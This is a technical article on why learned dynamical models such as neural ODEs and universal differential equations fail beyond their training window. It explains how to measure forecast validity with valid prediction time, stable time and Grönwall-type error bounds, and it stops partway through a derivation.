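# Why learned dynamical models fail beyond their training window, and how to measure and extend their forecasts

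## Learned vector fields and how they make forecasts

A dynamical system is anything whose condition changes over time according to a rule, such as a swinging pendulum, a reacting mixture of chemicals or an epidemic. Scientists usually write the rule as a differential equation, which gives the rate of change for every condition the system can be in. When the equation is unknown or only partly known, a neural network can stand in for what is missing. Modellers fit the network to recorded behaviour, then compute forward in time to make a forecast. Such models often reproduce the recording almost perfectly but go wrong soon after it ends. A weight on a spring can introduce most of the terms needed to explain why.

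### From a vector field to a trajectory

The state of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment. For a weight on a spring with some friction, two numbers are enough: the position q, measured from the rest point, and the velocity v. The vector field is the rule that gives the rate of change of the state at every state. In convenient units it might be

dq/dt = v
dv/dt = −q − 0.2v

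The equation for q is the definition of velocity. In the equation for v, −q is the pull of the spring and −0.2v is friction. If we plot q horizontally and v vertically, the vector field is an arrow at every point, and a trajectory is a path that follows the arrows. Here every trajectory spirals in towards (0, 0), and its distance from that point shrinks by nearly half with each turn.

A solver, or integrator, is a numerical method that follows the arrows in steps. Euler's method is the simplest. From the state (1, 0) the arrow is (0, −1), so a step of length 0.1 leads to (1, −0.1). The arrow there is (−0.1, −0.98), so the next step leads to (0.99, −0.198). Practical solvers evaluate the field several times per step and are far more accurate, though a poorly chosen one adds its own errors.

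A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a differential equation whose vector field is a neural network fitted to data. In symbols, dx/dt = f_θ(x), where x is the state and θ is the set of network weights. For the spring, the network takes q and v and returns two numbers, which the solver uses as their rates of change.

### Fitting the field and running it forward

Suppose someone has recorded the state x₁, x₂, …, x_M at times t₁, t₂, …, t_M. The stretch of time that these data cover is the training window. Training then goes round a loop:

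1. Propose a field. At the outset the weights are random, so the arrows are arbitrary.
2. Integrate the field from the first recorded state to the end of the window, and keep the predicted state x̂(tⱼ) at each recorded time.
3. Compare the prediction with the data. A common measure, the loss, is the mean squared distance, L(θ) = (1/M) Σⱼ ‖x̂(tⱼ) − xⱼ‖².
4. Work out how the loss would change with each weight, and move every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.
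5. Go back to step 2 with the new field, and stop when the loss no longer falls.

Adjusting the weights is the difficult part, because they affect the loss only through the solver. In *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018) treated the solver as a black box and computed the derivatives by solving another differential equation backwards in time. The alternative is to differentiate through the solver's individual steps.

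The loss compares predicted states with recorded ones, so it depends only on the total change that the vector field produces between observations. A field that is too strong just after one observation and too weak just before the next can therefore have as low a loss as the correct field.

To forecast, the solver repeats the integration with the weights frozen and continues past t_M, computing each new state from the last predicted one. The horizon is how far ahead of its starting state the forecast runs. Chen and colleagues wrote that such a model allows predictions "arbitrarily far forwards or backwards in time". A solver can usually return numbers for any time, but this does not guarantee that they are accurate, because the loss contains no terms for times after t_M.

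Often part of the equation is already known. A universal differential equation (UDE) keeps the known terms and lets a neural network supply the rest; the name comes from Rackauckas, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Differential Equations for Scientific Machine Learning*. Their example is a population of prey x and predators y. The modeller knows the birth rate α of the prey and assumes that predators die off in proportion to their number, but does not know how the species interact:

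dx/dt = αx + U₁(x, y)
dy/dt = −θ₁y + U₂(x, y)

U₁ and U₂ are the outputs of a network, θ₁ is a death rate to fit, and the training loop is unchanged. A neural ODE is the special case with no known terms.

### Why a close fit does not fix the field

A single recorded trajectory is a curve through the space of possible states. Training tests the learned vector field only along that curve, and infinitely many fields can have the same values there and differ elsewhere.

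The spring shows how much room this leaves. Take away the friction and start from (1, 0). The state now goes round a circle of radius 1 for ever, taking 6.28 time units per turn. Consider a whole family of fields, one for each value of a constant c:

dq/dt = v + c(1 − q² − v²)q
dv/dt = −q + c(1 − q² − v²)v

On the circle q² + v² equals 1, so the extra terms vanish and every member of the family fits the data with zero loss. Away from the circle, their behaviour depends on c. If r is the distance from the centre, the equations give dr/dt = cr(1 − r²). When c = 0, each trajectory circles the centre at its starting radius. When c is positive, every trajectory converges to the circle unless it starts at the centre. When c is negative, trajectories that start inside the circle converge to the centre, and those that start outside it diverge to infinity.

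The field's behavior off the circle matters even for forecasts that start on it, because no computed forecast stays exactly on the circle. Write r = 1 + δ for a small error δ, and the equation becomes dδ/dt ≈ −2cδ, so the error changes as e^(−2ct). With c = 0.5, the error shrinks about 500-fold in one turn. With c = −0.5, a state that starts at radius 1.001 reaches infinity after 6.2 time units, just short of a full turn. An accurate recording of half a turn could not distinguish these two fields, but a recording of many turns could, because with c = −0.5 the solver's small errors would grow and push the fitted trajectory off the circle during training.

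Li and Matzakos (2026) make the general point in *Long-Time Trajectory Approximation via SA-NODEs* that a small loss on short trajectories does not by itself guarantee accuracy over a long horizon. Kidger (2022) is more hopeful about scarce data, and suggests in *On Neural Differential Equations* that a single trajectory may be enough if it has enough observations. But the circle example suggests that extra observations help when they extend the path through new states or record the system recovering from a disturbance. Sampling the same clean curve more densely does not determine c. A preference for smooth fields does not determine it either, since every field in the family is smooth.

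### New times and new states

Time extrapolation means forecasting past the end of the training window, whether or not the states reached are new. State extrapolation means using the model at states unlike any in the training data. People often confuse the two. A network of the form f_θ(x) takes the state as input but not time, so forecasting past the window takes it outside its training data only when the forecast reaches unfamiliar states.

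The frictionless spring keeps returning to states it has already visited. If the training data cover one full turn, a forecast of the next ten turns extrapolates only in time, and the network never has to supply an arrow far from its data. The forecast can still fail if the learned field is badly behaved just off the circle, or if a slight error in speed adds up turn after turn.

A growing population is different, because every moment of the forecast after the data end involves a size that the data do not contain. Suppose the population's size N follows dN/dt = N(1 − N/1000), so that growth is nearly exponential at first and levels off at 1,000, and the data run from N = 1 to N = 10. Over that range the simpler field dN/dt = N is wrong by at most about one per cent, and ordinary measurement noise would hide the difference. At N = 500 the simpler field gives twice the true growth rate. At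 N = 1,000 the true rate is zero, but the simpler field gives a rate of 1,000.

Published experiments show the same contrast. Kidger trained a model on decaying oscillations over times 0 to 3 and got good results when running it to time 12. The training set held many oscillations, large and small, from random starting points. As an oscillation decays, it passes into the region where smaller ones began, so the training data probably covered the later states, though not the later times. *PHDME* (2026), a paper on physics-informed generative models, used a neural ODE as a baseline for predicting waves. The neural ODE closely reproduced the wave fronts, phases and amplitudes of a trajectory from its training set, but failed on trajectories that began from other displacements.

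Some networks take time as an extra input, so the field is f_θ(x, t). Every moment after the training window then brings an input outside the training range, even when the state is familiar. In the architecture that Li and Matzakos study, each hidden unit receives a term proportional to t. If the unit's response levels off at high and low inputs, as tanh does, that term eventually outweighs the state. The unit's output then stays near one extreme, and its contribution to the field no longer depends on the state. Kidger notes that a time input usually gives a neural ODE more capacity, but that modellers may prefer to remove it for a time series whose underlying rule does not change. A system under outside forcing, such as an epidemic affected by the seasons, does need some input of this kind.

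The difficulty is clearest in physics-informed neural networks, which Kidger distinguishes from neural ODEs. These networks represent the solution itself as a function of time (and of position, where relevant), and training penalises departures from a known equation. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020) found in *DPM* that such networks did poorly on many benchmark problems past the training times. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2023), earlier work had considered the plain version incapable of extrapolating at all. Learning the vector field avoids this particular problem, and the field is often simpler than the solution. The blog post *Scientific Machine Learning* gives the example of a predator-prey model, whose four short terms are far simpler than the curve of the cycles they generate.

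### Where trajectories end up

Over a long horizon, the fate of a forecast depends on a few large features of the vector field.

An equilibrium is a state at which every rate of change is zero, so the system does not change. A ball at the bottom of a bowl is at a stable equilibrium, and a ball balanced on top of an upturned bowl is at an unstable one. An attractor is a set of states towards which trajectories settle, and the bottom of the bowl is the simplest example.

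A limit cycle is an isolated repeating orbit. A stable one pulls in nearby trajectories, as the circle did with c = 0.5. A heart that returns to its usual beat after a shock behaves similarly. Li and Matzakos describe how each lap shrinks any displacement across the orbit. The laps don't correct a displacement along the orbit, which puts the forecast ahead of or behind the true system.

On a chaotic attractor, trajectories stay within bounds but never repeat, and those that start close together move apart. Similarly, two corks dropped side by side into a churning pool stay in the pool but soon drift far apart.

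One system can have several attractors. Each attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that lead to it. A forecast that crosses into another basin ends up on the wrong attractor, even if the model fitted the data well.

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate or converge. A small gap δ₀ becomes roughly δ₀e^(λt) after time t. A state made of several numbers has one exponent for each independent direction, and the largest usually determines whether a forecast error grows or shrinks. For the spring with friction, the largest is −0.1, so errors shrink. On a stable limit cycle it is zero, because a gap along the orbit neither grows nor shrinks on average. On a chaotic attractor it is positive, and a small error grows about 2.7-fold in one Lyapunov time, 1/λ.

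A learned vector field has its own equilibria, cycles, basins of attraction and Lyapunov exponents. The training loss does not measure any of these directly, and they may differ from those of the real system.

### From the first neural ODEs to 2026

Kidger traces the idea to the 1990s, when researchers were already training a network to match the dynamics of a chemical reaction. Wide interest began with a 2018 paper by Chen and colleagues, which included a test of extrapolation in time. They trained a model on 1,000 noisy spirals, each with its own starting point. The model integrates a hidden state and converts it to positions. With 30 observations per spiral, its error on points beyond those used in training was 0.16, against 0.39 for a recurrent network, an older type of sequence model.

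A less flattering result came two years later. Onken and Ruthotto (2020), in *Discretize-Optimize vs. Optimize-Discretize for Time-Series Regression and Continuous Normalizing Flows*, were mainly comparing two ways of computing the training gradients. They fitted neural ODEs to a single trajectory, 30 evenly spaced points on times 0 to 1.5, from the system

du₁/dt = −0.1u₁³ + 2u₂³
du₂/dt = −2u₁³ − 0.1u₂³

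with a start at (2, 0). Both methods of training produced models that appeared to match the true equation quite well. When Onken and Ruthotto ran the models on to time 6, both followed smooth equations that were simply different from the true one, and both oscillated much too fast. The field had no clock input to blame. The network even received the cubes of u₁ and u₂, which gave it a good part of the answer.

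The models may have oscillated too fast because they kept up something like the pace of their training data while the true motion slowed. The equation's trajectory spirals inwards, and because the rates depend on cubes, a turn of half the size takes four times as long. During the training window the system completes barely more than one turn, while its size falls from 2 to about 1.4. By time 6 the size is about 0.9, and a turn that took roughly 0.9 time units at the start takes nearly 5. The forecast therefore had to cross the inside of the spiral, where there were no data and the true motion is far slower than anything in the recording. Onken and Ruthotto did not test this explanation, but it fits the contrast with Kidger's decaying oscillations, where training data from many starting points covered the interior, although those oscillations followed a simpler, linear equation.

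Su, Lee and colleagues (2026) still report this failure in *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting*. Their neural ODEs fit a simulated epidemic almost exactly inside the training window but forecast it unreliably afterwards, even when every component of the state is observed.

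## Measuring when a forecast has failed

Most forecasts go wrong gradually, so the moment of failure depends on how much error a user will accept. Researchers usually set an error threshold in advance and record how long the forecast's error stays below it. This duration is called the valid prediction time (VPT).

### Valid prediction time

Schötz and Boers (2025), in *Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data*, give a precise definition. Let x(t) be the true state and x̂(t) the forecast, both starting from the same state. The normalised error is

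e(t) = ‖x̂(t) − x(t)‖ / σ

The double bars stand for the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between the two states. The scale σ is the standard deviation of the system: the root-mean-square distance between its state and its long-run average state. For a threshold ε,

VPT_ε = the longest time T for which e(t) ≤ ε at every test time t up to T

Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and the errors at times 1 to 5 are 0.05, 0.15, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.30. The VPT is 3. The low error at time 5 doesn't change this, because the forecast had already failed at time 4 and only happened to pass near the true state again.

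The words "at every test time" matter most for systems that repeat. Suppose a model of the frictionless spring, which goes round a circle of radius 1, runs 1 per cent too fast. Here σ is 1 and the error is 2 sin(0.005t), which passes the threshold of 0.4 at about time 40. By time 628 the forecast has gained a whole turn on the true system, and the error is back to zero. If VPT were the last time the error was below the threshold, this forecast would score more than 600 time units. *Position* (Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026), a paper on dynamical-systems methods for time series, describes VPT in words as the time that data and forecast take to diverge, but its formula, read literally, gives the last time below the threshold. Anyone who borrows code for this measure should check which rule it applies.

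### Choices that change the result

Euclidean distance combines all components of the state, so the component with the largest numbers dominates the error. If a model tracks thousands of prey and tens of predators, the predator forecast can be entirely wrong and hardly affect the error. Dividing each component by its standard deviation before computing the distance gives the components equal weight.

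Dividing by σ works for a system that keeps moving. The spring with friction comes to rest, so its long-run standard deviation is zero and the normalised error is undefined. The modeller then needs another scale, such as the size of the first swing or a tolerance in physical units. Some authors divide by the current size of the true state instead, which gives a relative error. This error becomes very large whenever the true state passes close to zero. It also depends on where zero lies, so a temperature forecast would score differently in Celsius and in kelvin. Shifting or rescaling the state does not change the result under Schötz and Boers' definition.

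How long a forecast lasts also depends on its starting state, because small errors in a chaotic system grow faster from some states than from others. Schötz and Boers distinguish a sequential test, in which the forecast starts from the last training observation, from a random test, in which it starts from a new state on the attractor. A sequential test on one trajectory has only one starting state, which may be easy or hard to forecast from.

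The valid prediction time (VPT) also depends on when the measurement starts. Many neural ODE studies integrate from the first recorded state, through the training window and past its end. The model was fit to the data inside that window, so a VPT that includes it will look much better than one that counts only from the window's end.

### Converting between thresholds

On a chaotic attractor, a small initial error δ (as a fraction of σ) grows roughly as δe^(λt). It reaches the threshold ε when t = ln(ε/δ)/λ, which is ln(ε/δ) Lyapunov times. The initial error cancels when we compare two thresholds, and this gives Schötz and Boers' conversion rule, with all times in Lyapunov times:

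VPT_ε₂ ≈ VPT_ε₁ + ln(ε₂/ε₁)

Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.4 adds ln 4, or about 1.4, Lyapunov times to the measured forecast time for the same model. A forecast that lasts 5.4 Lyapunov times at a threshold of 0.4 is therefore no better than one that lasts 4.0 at 0.1. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5, the range that Durstewitz and colleagues describe as common, adds about half a Lyapunov time.

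Schötz and Boers found the rule rough but usable. In their simulations, it was correct to at least one significant digit for models that performed well. The rule assumes that the learned dynamics are good enough for errors to grow at the system's own rate, and that the threshold is well below the level at which errors stop growing. Two unrelated states on the same attractor are typically about 1.4σ apart, so the error of a completely failed forecast levels off near that value.

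The rule does not apply to systems that are not chaotic. *Flow map learning in nonlinear vector autoregressive models* (2026) considers the alternatives for a model that advances in fixed steps. If every step shrinks existing errors, the total error levels off, and the paper treats the horizon as effectively infinite when that level is below the threshold. If steps neither shrink nor stretch errors, as with the frictionless spring, the total grows at worst in proportion to time. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.4 then makes the VPT four times as long. For example, the forecast that turns 1 per cent too fast passes 0.1 at time 10 and 0.4 at time 40. If the errors at successive steps are random and independent, the total grows only as the square root of time, and the same change makes the VPT about sixteen times as long.

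### Noise-free records

Published VPTs for the Lorenz system vary widely. The system, three equations that Edward Lorenz derived from a model of atmospheric convection, is the standard test case for chaotic forecasting. Schötz and Boers collected results from more than 20 studies and converted them to a threshold of 0.5. The converted VPTs range from one or two Lyapunov times for a neural network in 1992 to 13 for the best methods before their own. Their method, which fits high-degree polynomials in very high-precision arithmetic, reaches 36 Lyapunov times, and 105 when the data are also recorded to extra precision.

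Durstewitz and colleagues warn that valid prediction times (VPTs) above ten Lyapunov times have come only from completely noise-free benchmarks and do not represent any empirical setting. For a chaotic system, they would consider a VPT approaching one Lyapunov time desirable. They also object that the threshold used to define VPT is arbitrary and reflects "an author's subjective judgment" of what makes a forecast valid.

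The expression ln(ε/δ) shows how much noise shortens a forecast. 64-bit arithmetic has a relative error of roughly 10⁻¹⁶, and ln(0.5/10⁻¹⁶) is about 36. In Schötz and Boers' comparison, even a conventional solver using the true Lorenz equations reached only 32 Lyapunov times. If the starting state is wrong by 1 per cent of σ, the expression gives 3.9 Lyapunov times, and at 10 per cent it gives 1.6. Improving the learned vector field cannot raise this limit, although a better estimate of the starting state can.

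Noise that disturbs the system itself is more damaging than noise in the measurements, because it adds new errors throughout the forecast. Durstewitz and colleagues simulated the Lorenz system several times from the same starting state. With 1 per cent noise the runs soon separated, and with 10 per cent noise the researchers judged prediction beyond one Lyapunov time hopeless.

The two papers disagree less than they appear to. Schötz and Boers claim to have solved the forecasting of low-dimensional chaotic systems from noise-free data, and they treat measurement noise as a loss of precision. When trained on less precise data, their method forecast as well as a solver given the true equations and the same imprecise starting state. That comparison is worth copying in any simulated test, because a VPT of two Lyapunov times is excellent if the true equations would reach 2.1 but poor if they would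 reach 15.

### The forecasting breakdown point

Four studies of neural ODEs and UDEs, all with authors from the research company Vizuara AI Labs, report a different measure, the "forecasting breakdown point". They use the term in two senses. One is the time at which a forecast fails, which is close to a valid prediction time and can be used to judge how far ahead to trust a model. The other is the smallest share of the data that still gives a good forecast, which can help an experimenter decide how much data to collect.

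In *A Comparative Study of NeuralODE and Universal ODE Approaches* (2024), Vazquez Martinez, Dandekar and colleagues modelled the structure of a white dwarf star. The equation gives density as a function of distance from the centre, so distance takes the place of time. They computed 100 equally spaced points and trained on the first 100, 90, 80, 40, 20 or 10 of them, with no noise, 7 per cent noise or 35 per cent noise. Without noise, the neural ODE forecast the rest of the curve well when trained on 80 points but failed when trained on 40. The UDE, which already contained the linear terms of the equation, succeeded with 20 points and failed with 10.

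Vazquez Martinez and colleagues define the breakdown point as a time, but they report distances of 2.13 for the neural ODE and 0.53 for the UDE. These are the positions of the 40th and 10th data points, where the training data end, not where the forecasts failed. The UDE trained on 10 points forecast the next 20 accurately, so it actually failed at a distance of about 1.6.

Noise changed the ranking of the two methods. With 35 per cent noise and 80 training points, the neural ODE still recovered the shape of the curve, while the UDE overfitted the noise and failed. The study shows only one fit per setting, so this difference could be real or could be due to chance in a single training run.

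A low training loss can accompany a worse forecast, because a short stretch of curve is easier to fit. The neural ODE that failed had a loss of 7.1 × 10⁻⁵, lower than the 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ it reached on the full data set. The UDE's loss at breakdown was more than a thousand times lower than its loss on the full data.

*Scientific Machine Learning in Ecological Systems* (Devgupta, Dandekar and colleagues, 2024) tested forecasts of the predator-prey equations, using 101 points from time 0 to 10. The neural ODE forecast well when trained on 50 per cent of the data, showed slight errors at 40 per cent and broke down at 35 per cent. The UDE, which was given the birth rate of the prey and the death rate of the predators, still worked at 35 per cent, began to fail at 31 per cent and broke down at 30 per cent. The headline figures of 35 and 30 per cent are therefore the shares of data at which the forecasts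 failed, although a summary table in the paper lists the UDE's forecasts at 30 per cent as accurate.

The neural ODE may have failed when trained on 35 per cent of the record because that share leaves out the last part of the population cycle. With the parameters and starting point that Devgupta and colleagues chose, one cycle lasts about 4.1 time units. The first 40 per cent of the record covers times 0 to 4, almost a complete cycle, while the first 35 per cent stops at 3.5. Devgupta and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the useful advice is to train on at least one cycle, whatever percentage of the record that is.

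*Forecasting N-Body Dynamics* (Suriya, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) simulates three bodies moving under gravity, with 70 time points and one set of starting conditions. The abstract defines the breakdown point as a share of the data, but the introduction defines it as a time horizon. The neural ODE needed 90 per cent of the data, while the UDE succeeded with 20 per cent and failed with 10. The headline figures of 90 and 20 per cent are shares that were sufficient, so they cannot be compared directly with the predator-prey figures. The table reports the noise-free results on a common basis.

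| Study | Model | Smallest share that worked | Largest share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vazquez Martinez and colleagues | Neural ODE | 80% | 40% |
| Vazquez Martinez and colleagues | UDE | 20% | 10% |
| Devgupta and colleagues | Neural ODE | 40% | 35% |
| Devgupta and colleagues | UDE | 35% (31% in part) | 30% |
| Suriya and colleagues | Neural ODE | 90% | 80% |
| Suriya and colleagues | UDE | 20% | 10% |

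In all three systems the UDE needed less data, which is plausible because part of its equation was correct from the start. The percentages themselves are less trustworthy, because none of these studies gives a numerical threshold for failure. Vazquez Martinez and colleagues judged the forecasts from plots, and so did Devgupta and colleagues, who mention root-mean-square error but never say what value counts as a breakdown. Suriya and colleagues ask for a "physically plausible" forecast. When their neural ODE trained on 80 per cent of the data, it followed the positions closely but began to miss the velocities, so someone who checked only the positions might have judged the forecast a success.

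The percentage of data used for training depends on the length of the record, which the experimenter chose. If Devgupta and colleagues had simulated 20 time units instead of 10, the same training window would have been half as large a percentage of the data. A smaller training percentage also means a longer forecast. A model trained on 90 per cent of the three-body data has to forecast 7 points, while one trained on 20 per cent has to forecast 56. Varying the training window while keeping the forecast horizon fixed would be a better way to find out how much data a model needs.

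### The Lorenz result in Lyapunov times

In *Modeling Chaotic Lorenz ODE System Using Scientific Machine Learning*, Kashyap, Dandekar and colleagues (2024) use "breakdown point" to mean the time at which a forecast fails. They conclude that their neural ODE and UDE both forecast the Lorenz system well up to 15 time units and break down afterwards. The system's largest Lyapunov exponent is about 0.906, so 15 time units are 13.6 Lyapunov times. That would beat the best result before Schötz and Boers.

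But the count starts at time 0, and most of those 15 units lie inside the training window. The neural ODE was trained on times 0 to 10, leaving 5 time units of forecast, or about 4.5 Lyapunov times. The plot of the UDE's training runs to time 8, leaving 7 units, or about 6.3 Lyapunov times. Kashyap and colleagues summarize the forecasts as 60 and 66.7 per cent beyond the training data, which matches neither window.

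Even the shorter figures are upper estimates. The study gives no numerical criterion, and it describes the neural ODE's forecast to time 15 as matching the data at some points and diverging at others. A VPT would have ended at the first serious divergence. The data also contained no noise, and when Kashyap and colleagues added some, neither model predicted accurately.

### Stable time

After the two Lorenz models broke down, the neural ODE's forecast flattened into a straight line, while one variable of the UDE's forecast diverged to large negative values. Valid prediction time does not distinguish these failures, because it measures only how long the forecast runs before its error first crosses a fairly small threshold.

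Stable time does. White, Kilbertus and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilized Neural Differential Equations for Learning Dynamics with Explicit Constraints*, define it as

T_stab = max{t : E(t) < E_stab}

where E(t) is the relative error, ‖x̂(t) − x(t)‖ / ‖x(t)‖. It is the last time at which the error is under the bound. They set the bound at 1,000, so a forecast counts as stable even when it misses the true state by hundreds of times that state's own size. Stable time therefore measures whether and when a forecast blows up, and says almost nothing about accuracy. The flat Lorenz forecast would probably count as stable to the end of any test. A long stable time is worth having in a simulator that must not crash, but it should always appear next to a VPT.

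Using the last time under the bound causes little trouble here, because a forecast that has grown to a thousand times the size of the true state rarely comes back under the bound. With a threshold of 0.4, forecasts would often come back under the threshold after exceeding it.

### Why one average error is not enough

Many studies report a single mean squared error over the whole test. This hides when the forecast failed and can make a useful model look no better than a trivial one.

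Suppose a forecast of a chaotic system is nearly perfect for 5 Lyapunov times and then fails quickly. Its squared error, in units of the system's variance σ², is close to 0 before the failure and averages about 2 afterwards, the value for two unrelated states. Over a test of 10 Lyapunov times, the mean is about 1. A forecast that always gives the system's long-run average state also has a mean squared error of 1, by the definition of σ², so the two tie even though only the first predicted how the system would change. Over a test of 20 Lyapunov times, the first forecast's mean error rises to about 1.5, which is worse than that of the constant forecast.

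*Dynamical errors in machine learning forecasts* (2025) plots error against forecast time for several kinds of network. On two of its systems, including the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic model of flame fronts, the error of most networks rises and then levels off. After that, a longer test only adds more saturated error to the average. On the Lorenz system, three of the networks keep their errors bounded for 10 Lyapunov times, while another breaks down after about one. Durstewitz and colleagues call mean squared error meaningless for chaotic systems after some finite time.

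A few unstable forecasts can also dominate an average over trajectories. If 99 forecasts have an error of 0.1 and one has an error of 1,000, the mean is about 10, which is far from every individual error. White and colleagues averaged relative errors over 100 test trajectories, and in three of their experiments they left out the confidence intervals because these diverged along with the unstable forecasts. They also noticed that some test runs stayed stable much longer than others. A median would have been less sensitive to the worst runs, and a plot of the individual curves would have shown how many such runs there were.

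### A test protocol

Nayanananda and Xie (2026), in *Rollout Scheduling for Chaotic Neural ODEs*, give a good example of how to test. They trained neural ODEs on three chaotic systems, including the Lorenz system, to see whether it helps to adapt the length of each training forecast to local instability. Several of the steps below follow their practice, and the others address the weaknesses of the studies above.

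1. Fix the error measure, its scale and the threshold before looking at any results. The threshold should come from the use of the forecast where possible: a hospital that can cope with admissions 20 per cent above plan has already chosen one. Otherwise, report two. Nayanananda and Xie recorded the first crossing of 0.3 and also of 0.5. State whether the clock starts at the end of the training data or at the first recorded state.

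2. Hold out later times and new starting states as separate test sets. To test later times, continue the training trajectories past the end of the window. To test new states, start elsewhere and run for no longer than the training window. The spring field with c = 0.5 passes any test on later times, but from a start at radius 0.5 its forecast drifts outwards while the true spring stays at that radius. Use a further set of data to choose the network size and other settings, so that the test data remain unseen.

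3. Use many starting states and train the model several times with different random seeds, which set the initial weights. Nayanananda and Xie used 50 test windows, each 15 Lyapunov times long, and five seeds for every configuration. Starting states taken from one long trajectory should be well separated, because neighbouring starts give nearly the same result. To compare two models, give them the same starts and seeds and look at the differences pair by pair. When Nayanananda and Xie did this, adapting the training length brought no consistent improvement. They were careful to add that their confidence intervals did not show the methods to be equally accurate either.

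4. Compare the model with simple forecasts that cannot blow up. One repeats the last observed state, another gives the long-run average, and for an oscillation a third repeats the last observed cycle. If the only comparison is with an unstable neural ODE, almost anything will look good. *Diffusion-Based Rollouts as a Stabilization Mechanism for Long-Horizon Environmental Forecasting* (2026) makes this point about its own results: a large relative improvement can arise because the comparison forecast becomes unstable, even when neither forecast is accurate. In a simulated test, also run the true equations from the same noisy starting states, which shows how much of the error is unavoidable.

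5. Plot the error against time on a logarithmic scale, with a thin line for each start and a thick one for the median. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, and its slope is the growth rate. Growth in proportion to time appears as a curve that gradually flattens, and a level stretch at the end usually means that the forecast has lost all connection with the true trajectory. If the line is already high at the start, the starting state or the fit was poor. A sudden jump calls for a look at the trajectory itself, since the forecast may have crossed into another basin of attraction.

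6. Report the spread of the valid prediction times as well as the median. The 10th and 90th percentiles are enough for most purposes. Keep the variation between seeds apart from the variation between starts. If the results differ mainly between seeds, the training is unreliable, and training several models and checking each one may help. If they differ mainly between starts, some parts of the state space are harder to forecast than others, and a user may be able to learn which.

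7. Score long-run behaviour separately. In Nayanananda and Xie's tests on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, most configurations gave useful short forecasts, yet every long run eventually failed. Stable time detects blow-up, and for chaotic systems a distance between the long-run distributions of true and predicted states can detect subtler failures.

8. Mark every forecast that was still valid when the test record ended. Its VPT is at least the length of the record, and the true value is unknown. Suppose five forecasts fail at 2.1, 3.0 and 3.4 Lyapunov times, and two are still valid when the record stops at 5. The median is 3.4 however long the last two would have lasted. The mean is at least 3.7, and a report that gives it as exactly 3.7 understates the model. If more than half the forecasts outlast the record, even the median is unknown, and the test needs a longer record or a stricter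 threshold. Nayanananda and Xie state explicitly that none of their valid times ran into this limit.

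## Estimating how fast the error will grow

A modeller can measure a valid prediction time only once the true trajectory is available. Before then, they can estimate it from the error in the starting state, the error in the learned vector field and the rate at which nearby trajectories separate. Grönwall's inequality combines these into an upper bound on the forecast error. The bound is easy to derive but often far too high, and a small change to the derivation makes it much tighter.

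### The Grönwall bound

Suppose the true system follows dx/dt = f(x), the model follows dx̂/dt = f̂(x̂), and both start from the same state. The error x̂ − x then changes at the rate f̂(x̂) − f(x).

1. Subtract and add f(x̂), the true field at the predicted state. The rate becomes [f̂(x̂) − f(x̂)] + [f(x̂) − f(x)].
2. The part f̂(x̂) − f(x̂) is the field error: the difference between the learned and true fields at the same state. Assume that its size never exceeds d.
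3. The part f(x̂) − f(x) is the difference between the true field's values at two states. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest ratio between a difference in the field and the difference in state that produces it, so this part is at most L times the current error.
4. If E is the size of the error, it therefore grows at a rate of at most LE + d. Solving dE/dt = LE + d from E = 0 gives the worst case after a time T:

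E(T) ≤ d(e^(LT) − 1)/L

At short horizons the right-hand side is close to dT, because the field errors add up with little growth. At longer horizons, most of the increase comes from the growth of earlier errors. *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations* (Janvier, Salomon and Meunier, 2026) derives a more detailed form in which a field error at time s is multiplied by e^(L(T−s)), so the earliest errors have the longest time to grow. If L = 1, T = 4.6 and the field error is constant, 64 per cent of the right-hand side comes from errors made in the first time unit.

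To find the usable horizon, set the bound equal to the largest acceptable error ε and solve for T:

T = (1/L) ln(1 + Lε/d)

With d = 0.001, L = 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the horizon is ln 101, or about 4.6 time units. A field ten times more accurate extends it only to ln 1001, or about 6.9. Doubling the original horizon to 9.2 would take a field about a hundred times more accurate. When trajectories separate exponentially, the horizon grows only logarithmically with accuracy, so each tenfold reduction in field error adds about 2.3/L time units.

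### Errors in the starting state

If the forecast starts with an error δ, that error grows too, and the bound becomes

E(T) ≤ δe^(LT) + d(e^(LT) − 1)/L

Over a long horizon, a field error of d adds about as much to the forecast error as a starting error of d/L, so it is useful to compare d/L with the actual starting error. With L = 1, a tolerance of 0.1, a field error of 0.001 and a starting error of 0.01, the horizon is 2.2. Making the field ten times more accurate raises it only to 2.3, while making the starting state ten times more accurate raises it to 3.9. A modeller in this position should improve the measurements rather than the network.

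*Unrolled gradients in disguise* (Janvier and Meunier, 2026) follows the starting error and the field error through two steps of Euler's method. The expansion uses the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each component of the field changes with each component of the state. The learned field's Jacobian multiplies the starting error at each step, and in the second step it also multiplies the field error made in the first.

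The second step adds a term, the difference between the true and learned Jacobians in the direction of motion. This is the rate at which the field error changes along the true path. A model may match the field closely at a recorded state but have the wrong slope there, so its field error rises as soon as the system leaves that state.

### Why the bound can be far too high

*Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) warns that a bound with a single Lipschitz constant L is useful only over very short times. In its example of L = 5 over two time units, the bound multiplies a starting error by about 22,000 and a field error by about 4,400. A field error of 0.001 therefore gives a bound of 4.4, which is no help to someone who needs an error below 0.1. The paper suggests computing separate constants for different components of the state, on short successive intervals.

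A more basic problem is that L measures how much the field changes between two states but ignores the direction of the change. The frictionless spring from the first section has the field dq/dt = v and dv/dt = −q, which carries every state round a circle at the same angular speed. The field's values at two states differ by a vector whose length equals the distance between the states, so L = 1. But that vector is perpendicular to the line joining the states, so the distance between them never changes.

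Suppose a model of this spring has a field error of at most 0.001. Existing errors don't grow, so new ones can only add up, and the total error at T = 20 is at most 0.001 × 20 = 0.02. The Grönwall bound at T = 20 is about 485,000.

### The one-sided growth rate

Only the part of the field difference that points along the line between two states changes the distance between them. The one-sided growth rate μ counts this part alone:

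μ = the largest value of (f(x) − f(y)) · (x − y) / ‖x − y‖² over all pairs of states x and y
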